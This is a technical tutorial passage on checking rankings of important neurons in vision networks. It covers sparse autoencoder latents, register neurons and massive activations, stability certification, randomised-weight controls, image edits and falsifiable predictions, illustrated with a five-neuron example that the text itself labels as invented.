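A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, as neuron 136 does to snow and dogs. Dey and colleagues point out that the preferred stimulus alone can be misleading for such neurons. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because single neurons in the brain also respond to several independent stimuli, as Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) note in *AutoPsych*.

When a neuron responds to several features, the first step is to check which of them appear in the image. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, neuron 136 is probably responding to the dog. If it shows a dog in the snow, the neuron could be responding to the dog, the snow or both, and its activation alone can't show which. Covering the dog and the snow separately would be more informative. The ranking can be correct in either case, but naming neuron 136 is not a useful explanation until someone has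 identified what it is responding to.

### Ranking latents instead of neurons

A common remedy is to rank sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, as Dreyer and colleagues did for CLIP. The autoencoder rebuilds each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of latents plus a constant. A popular version keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

Suppose a neuron's reconstructed activation is 0.8 × (dog latent) + 0.6 × (snow latent). For a photograph of a dog, the dog latent is 5 and the snow latent is 0, so the activation is 4. For a photograph of a ski slope, the dog latent is 0 and the snow latent is 10, so the activation is 6. The neuron could rank highly for both images, while a ranking of latents would list "dog" for the first and "snow" for the second.

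*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared how interpretable latents and neurons are. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 visualisations at random from both groups. Each showed what most activated a latent or neuron, including the image, the patch and the class. Without knowing which group a visualisation came from, raters judged it interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), and wrote a short explanation. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 people recruited from outside the field. Both sets of raters found latents significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

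The researchers then described 6,600 latents in three vision transformers. One latent in an early layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. Another, in a later layer, responds to the foreheads of various animals. Latents in the middle layers were harder to describe. Some of them respond to the narrow space between two objects, and others to vanishing points.

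Latents also preserved the output better than neurons did. Using 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the researchers kept the highest-ranked units in each layer and set the others to their median values. Averaged over different numbers of kept units, latents preserved 94% of the target score in one transformer, compared with 61% for neurons. This comparison probably favours latents, because few are active at once and a short list can include most of the active ones.

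The blind test shares some weaknesses with labels based on strong responses. Raters saw the images that activated each latent most, and nobody tested whether their explanations predicted its activation on other images. A latent that looks interpretable in those images could still be unclear at the activation level it has in a particular photograph. The latents also came from tokens passed between a transformer's blocks, so the result may not apply to the hidden elements of an MLP.

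Researchers disagree about how to measure whether latents are interpretable. The usual method, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe it in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, is to write a one-sentence explanation of a latent and test how well a language model can use it to predict the latent's activation. A low score could mean that the latent is hard to interpret or that the explanation is poor.

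A ranking of latents also depends on the autoencoder. Researchers choose how many latents it has and how many can be active at once, and there are no agreed values for vision transformers. A larger autoencoder might replace one "dog" latent with several for different breeds, and perhaps none of these would reach the top ten. The autoencoder also rebuilds the activations only approximately. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance in a layer's activations unexplained. The ranking would omit anything in that unexplained part, even though some of it could be important to the image.

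## Separating image features from artefacts of the ranking

Knowing what a top-ranked neuron responds to doesn't explain why it ranked so high. A neuron can reach the top ten because of how the network works, which images are in the reference set or how the score treats its activation range, and the list can look equally plausible in each case. The table lists four warning signs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Control |
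|---|---|---|
| The same neurons rank high for most images | They are almost always on, or their role doesn't depend on the image | Count how often each neuron enters the top ten |
| The ranking changes with the reference set | Outliers, too few images or a different mix of images | Rank again with resampled and shifted sets |
| The ranking may not depend on what the network learned | The score mostly reflects the image or the network's structure | Rank again with random weights |
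| The ranking stays the same without the object | The neurons respond to the background or to something that accompanies the object | Edit the object or the background out |

### Neurons that rank high for most images

To check for the first symptom, researchers can rank the neurons for every reference image and count how often each one enters the top ten. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a neuron enters the top ten for an average of 10 / 2,048, or about 0.5%, of images. With 50,000 images, that is about 244 appearances per neuron.

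Real counts won't be this even, because more photographs contain grass than harps. A neuron that enters the top ten for 2% of images may just detect a common feature, but one that enters it for half of them needs an explanation. Since each image has only ten places, at most 20 neurons can appear that often, and a researcher can inspect them all by hand.

Counting within each class helps too. If the reference set contains many dogs, a dog-face neuron can have a high overall count but rarely appear for bridges or teapots. An always-on neuron, such as A in the five-neuron example, would appear for every class.

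The count also depends on which score ranks the neurons. A's min-max score is 0.52 on an average image, while a neuron that rarely responds scores close to zero on most images, so A would rank in the top ten for many images. The z-score prevents this, because no neuron can be three or more standard deviations above its own mean on more than 10% of the reference images, however its activations are distributed. If a neuron ranks high for most images by min-max score but not by z-score, its steady activation is the likely reason.

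A low count doesn't prove that a neuron's rank is meaningful, since neurons with tiny ranges, such as E, may reach the top ten on only a few images.

### Register neurons and massive activations

Some neurons in vision transformers are very active on nearly every image because their role has little to do with what the image shows. They produce the few tokens with abnormally large values, which usually appear in uniform areas such as a plain background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* calls them register neurons. The researchers studied a version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The outlier tokens appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. The search for register neurons has three steps:

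1. For each image, find the positions where the token's overall size exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. Average each neuron's activation over these positions and over all images, using only layers before the outliers appear.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, such as the top ten in OpenCLIP.

To test whether the register neurons create the outliers, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a randomly chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. Random neurons did not have this effect, even when given the register neurons' high activations.

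Setting register neurons to zero reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, but accuracy stayed at 71.3% when the researchers moved the neurons' activations to an extra blank token outside the image. The network therefore depends on these outlier activations, even when they are outside the image tokens.

The large values, called massive activations, occur in a few fixed elements of the outlier tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also examined vision transformers and found fewer than four massive activations per image in large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Their sizes were nearly constant across 1,000 images. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP greatly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their means hardly changed it.

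These results show how a neuron can matter to the network without representing the image's content. A massive activation's contribution, like neuron A's, nearly disappears when measured from the mean instead of zero.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a large constant might be useful. If a ReLU neuron's total input is −1, a small change to the image can switch the neuron on, but if a massive activation lowers the total to −50, the same change has no effect. This makes the network's response to slightly altered images more stable.

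In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 71.7%. Zeroing the four largest also reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack, from 39.8% to 21.9%. Part of the damage could have occurred because replacing activations with zero instead of their mean put the network in an unusual state. Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in a ResNet, so convolutional networks need checking too.

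The outlier tokens carry information about the image. In DINOv2, a simple classifier that received only an outlier token identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. However, the network may not need this information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that adding blank "register" tokens during training removes the outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* then replaced these registers' values in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, which changed the accuracy of four DINOv2 models by at most 0.2 percentage points.

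Each model has to be checked for outlier tokens. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in small as well as large models, but not in the original DINO or the base-size DINOv2. In the large DINOv2, they found patches that attracted unusually high attention although their tokens were not unusually large. This may be because they measured the tokens after the last block, where *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that this model's outliers shrink.

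If a ranking uses the maximum over tokens, a simple precaution is to leave out the outlier positions and any register tokens, then see which neurons drop out of the top ten.

### When the reference set changes the ranking

A ranking can change because the reference set is too small or represents a different kind of image. To test whether the set is too small, researchers can draw many random samples from it, rank the neurons with each sample and count how many of the top ten stay the same. Reporting how often each neuron appears in the top ten is also useful, because neurons around tenth place can swap in and out after tiny changes in their scores.

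Two random selections of ten from 2,048 neurons share only 0.05 neurons on average, so almost any overlap between top tens looks impressive. A stricter baseline is the overlap between different photographs ranked with the same reference set. If a dog photograph's top tens under two samples of reference images share seven neurons, but the top tens for the dog and a teapot also share seven, the stable part of the ranking is probably not specific to the dog.

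Changing the reference set changes what the ranking measures. Suppose the new set contains only photographs of dogs, and D's mean rises from 0.4 to 5 with a standard deviation of 2. D's z-score for the dog on the lawn falls from 4.7 to 0.5. If most of the dogs are indoors, C (grass) keeps its z-score of 3 and overtakes D. Both rankings can be correct, because a dog's face is unusual among photographs in general and a lawn is unusual among these photographs of dogs.

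A neuron that stays in the top ten for both sets is a safer choice for a general description of the image. But a neuron that drops out for one set isn't necessarily an artefact.

### Guarantees from Certified Circuits

Resampling shows how stable a selection was in the samples that researchers happened to draw. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a guarantee for sets of neurons that represent a class. The main experiments use 50 photographs per class and channels from ResNets:

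1. Delete each photograph with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20.
2. Score the channels on the remaining photographs and select the top fraction in each layer.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each channel is selected.
4. Keep a channel if a statistical test shows that its selection rate is above 95%, reject it if the rate is below 5%, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The guarantee follows from how deletion works. Changing one photograph can affect only the samples that include it, which is 40% of them. A channel with a selection rate above 95% therefore stays above 55%, so most samples still select it. Changing two photographs can affect 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the samples, which could reduce the rate to 31%. In general, the number of changes that a selection can withstand is

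*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log(*p*), rounded down,

where τ is the required selection rate and *p* is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, *r* is 1. A change can be an added, removed or replaced photograph.

Anani and colleagues state that the procedure would still certify the same channels after such a change. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that most samples would still select them. A channel whose selection rate fell to 55% would no longer meet the 95% threshold.

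To test the selections, they set all other channels to zero and measured how often the network still recognised photographs of the class. The table shows the best results for ResNet-101 across set sizes, averaged over 100 ImageNet classes. The full network's accuracy was 78%.

| Score used to select channels | Accuracy, ordinary selection | Accuracy, certified selection | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
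|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Activation | 80% | 82% | 70% | 50% |
| Rank on each image | 81% | 82% | 70% | 59% |

Certification made the sets smaller for all three scores, but it improved accuracy substantially only for relevance. In a vision transformer, the certified and ordinary selections differed by at most about two percentage points.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because each selection of channels was tested only on images assigned to its own class. A network that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. This could explain how a certified selection outperforms the full network. On ImageNet-O, which contains images of objects outside the network's classes, the certified selections still predicted the assigned class 98% of the time. They may therefore favour their class even when the image doesn't show it. Testing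 each selection on images from other classes would measure this bias.

The evidence for stability is more direct. Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times with different random deletions, and the resulting sets had an average overlap of 0.973, where 1 means identical. This shows that 1,000 samples are enough for a stable result, but all the runs started from the same photographs. When the team used photographs from other collections, certified sets usually overlapped more than ordinary ones, although the results varied widely on ImageNet-O.

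A stronger guarantee requires more photographs. Raising the probability of deletion to 99% increases *r* to 59, but most samples from a set of 50 photographs would then contain one or none. With 1,000 photographs per class, certified selections at this deletion probability still did better than ordinary ones.

These guarantees apply to a class, but the argument works for any procedure that selects neurons from a set of images. For a single photograph, the procedure could be a min-max ranking that keeps the photograph fixed and varies the reference set. In the five-neuron example, D ranks last because its activation on one reference image is 40. That image has a 60% chance of being deleted from each sample. If D's next-highest activation is 7, D ranks first in the samples without that image and last in the others. It is therefore selected about 60% of the time, and the procedure would leave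 it undecided.

The extra computation is small because the network processes each reference image only once. In the experiments on ResNet-101, 1,000 samples took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary selection.

### Randomised weights

A list of dog-related neurons can look right just because the photograph contains a dog. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a test of this problem for heatmaps. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that many heatmap methods produced nearly the same pictures as before. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, often produced similar pictures. Such heatmaps can look convincing because people notice edges, even if the heatmaps reveal little about what the network learned.

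This test needs some changes for neurons. After randomisation, channel 136 is unrelated to the old channel 136, so the two top-ten lists would share few neurons even if the ranking method were useless. Low overlap is therefore not evidence that the method works.

It is more informative to randomise only the layers after the one being ranked, which keeps the neurons and their activations the same. A ranking by activation cannot change, which confirms that it doesn't measure how the network uses the neurons. A ranking by contribution should change. In the five-neuron layer, suppose shuffling the weights gives A 0.7, B 0.1, C 0.9, D 0.05 and E 0.3:

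| Neuron | Contribution with trained weights | Contribution with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| A (almost always on) | 0.45 | 6.30 |
| B (fur) | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| C (grass) | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| D (dog face) | 4.20 | 0.30 |
| E (tiny responses) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

D drops from first place to fourth, so its original rank depended on the trained weights. E stays last because its activation is small. In a real layer, researchers can repeat the shuffle many times and compare each shuffled top ten with the original. If they typically share eight neurons, activations largely determined the original ranking.

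Randomising the whole network is still useful for testing the descriptions of top-ranked neurons. If the top neurons in a random network also receive labels such as "dog face", the labelling method is probably describing the photograph rather than the neurons. This applies less to early layers, where even random filters can respond to edges and colours. Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks learn from the images but don't learn what the classes look like, and many of the heatmaps hardly changed for them either.

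If the results do change, the ranking depends on what the network learned. This is only a minimum requirement, because the ranking could still assign importance to the wrong neurons.

Researchers can also check a ranking by copying a highly active neuron and setting all the copy's outgoing weights to zero, so that the copy cannot affect the output. A ranking by contribution should give the copy a score of 0, while a ranking by activation gives it the same score as the original.

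### Features that accompany the object

Grass often appears in photographs of dogs, so a neuron that responds to grass can seem to be a dog neuron. Editing the photograph can show which of the two the neuron responds to. Suppose one edited version replaces the dog with more lawn, and another replaces the lawn with a plain floor. The table gives invented activations for the five neurons and how much each neuron's change lowers the "dog" logit.

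| Neuron | Original | Without the dog | Without the lawn | Logit lost without the dog | Logit lost without the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (almost always on) | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B (fur) | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.24 | 0.18 |
| C (grass) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| D (dog face) | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.13 | 0.07 |
| E (tiny responses) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | 7.36 | 0.60 |

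E and C have the highest min-max scores for the original photograph, with or without the dog, but fall to the bottom when the lawn is removed. The ranking had picked out a real and unusual feature of the photograph, the lawn rather than the dog.

The last two columns use the edited photographs as baselines. In the last hidden layer, the losses add up exactly to the change in the logit, so they show how much each neuron contributed to the effect of the dog or the lawn. B and D account for nearly all of the dog's effect.

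If a background neuron makes a large contribution, the ranking may be correct and the network may be relying on the background. The red colouring in the melanoma experiment by Dreyer and colleagues was one such case. Calling the neuron an artefact would hide a real weakness of the network, though it would be a mistake to describe it as a dog neuron.

*Certified Circuits* offers some visual evidence that unstable channels often respond to things that appear alongside the object. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. The procedure dropped the undecided channels because their selection depended on which photographs were in the sample. However, a channel that responds to a feature present in nearly every photograph of a class would pass this test, so a wrist channel could be certified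 if every watch in the set were on a wrist.

Editing an object out of a photograph can introduce its own artefacts. A blurred edge or an unnatural texture may change a neuron's activation even if the neuron doesn't respond to the object. As a control, researchers can make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the photograph. They should also check that the editing software hasn't filled the gap with a new object.

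Planted features avoid some of this uncertainty, because the researcher knows in advance which part of the image matters. For example, a researcher can write the name of one object on a photograph of another. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* tested CLIP on about 1,000 such images, and CLIP chose the written name over the real object in 50.5% of cases. Covering the text with the average colour of the area reduced this to 7.6%. Using register neurons to move the outlier tokens onto the text reduced it to 7.5%, because a patch loses its local information when it becomes an outlier.

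The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the text caused most of the errors. The experiment doesn't identify the neurons that respond to the text, but similar images could be used to test a ranking. If CLIP labels an apple "pizza" because of the writing, the neurons ranked as contributing most to "pizza" should become much less active when the text is covered. If they don't, the ranking has missed the known cause.

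In other networks, a planted feature is useful only if the network relies on it. Researchers can confirm that it does by removing the feature and checking that the output changes. Even then, this shows which part of the image is important but doesn't give the correct list of neurons, because the network may spread the feature over many of them.

### Predictions that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a network, whether or not it reflects how the network works. They want researchers to still use intuition, but as a starting point for claims that an experiment could prove wrong. They also recommend measuring results instead of only inspecting examples, comparing those results with a baseline, and testing whether explanations help people.

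The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" cannot be tested, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since some might exist by chance or have no effect on the output. A better prediction is that removing them will lower accuracy.

The strongest version of the test also specifies which images removing neurons should affect and by how much. Removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should lower it further. The test also includes a competing explanation, that the network represents curves through combinations of neurons. If so, removing such a combination should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

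Redundancy can make a clear prediction fail even if the main idea is right. If removing one curve detector changes nothing, the network doesn't need that particular neuron, but it may still use curve detectors.

A prediction is also a weak test if almost any neuron would pass it. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) examined ten neurons from a version of CLIP, all chosen because they responded selectively to a concept. Their selectivity scores were all close to the maximum of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. The standard deviation rose to 0.07 when the score also included each neuron's effect on the output, its stability when images were altered and how well people recognised the concept. Selectivity alone could not distinguish these neurons, but ten neurons are too few to show that the combined score is good.

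Neuron D can serve as an example of a stronger claim: "D ranks first for this photograph because it responds to the dog's face, and it carries most of the face's effect on the 'dog' logit." Setting D to zero would not test this. In the last hidden layer, the logit must fall by 4.2, whatever D responds to. The following test could fail:

1. Cover the dog's face. D should fall from 6.0 to below 1.5.
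2. In separate copies, cover areas of the same size on the dog's body, its collar and the lawn, without covering the face. D should stay above 4.5 each time.
3. Return to the copy with the covered face, set D back to 6.0 and run the rest of the network. This should restore more than half of the lost logit.

Suppose covering the face lowers D to 0.5 and B to 3.4, and leaves the other neurons unchanged. The logit falls by 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 4.39. Restoring D brings back 3.85, or 88% of the loss, so the claim passes. If D had fallen to 1.0 and B to zero, the loss would have been 7.1. Restoring D would have brought back only 3.5, or 49%, and the claim would have failed.

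| Result | What it refutes |
|---|---|
| D stays at 1.5 or above when the face is covered | D responds mainly to the face |
| D falls to 4.5 or below when only the collar is covered | D responds to the face and not the collar |
| D falls by a similar amount wherever the cover is placed | The loss of the face caused the fall |
| Restoring D brings back half of the lost logit or less | D carries most of the face's effect |

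The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so researchers should set them before making the edits. They should also repeat the test on new photographs, for example 100 pictures of dogs for which D ranks in the top ten, and decide in advance how many must pass. If 80 must pass and only 30 do, the claim may still hold for the original photograph, but "dog face" is not a reliable description of D.
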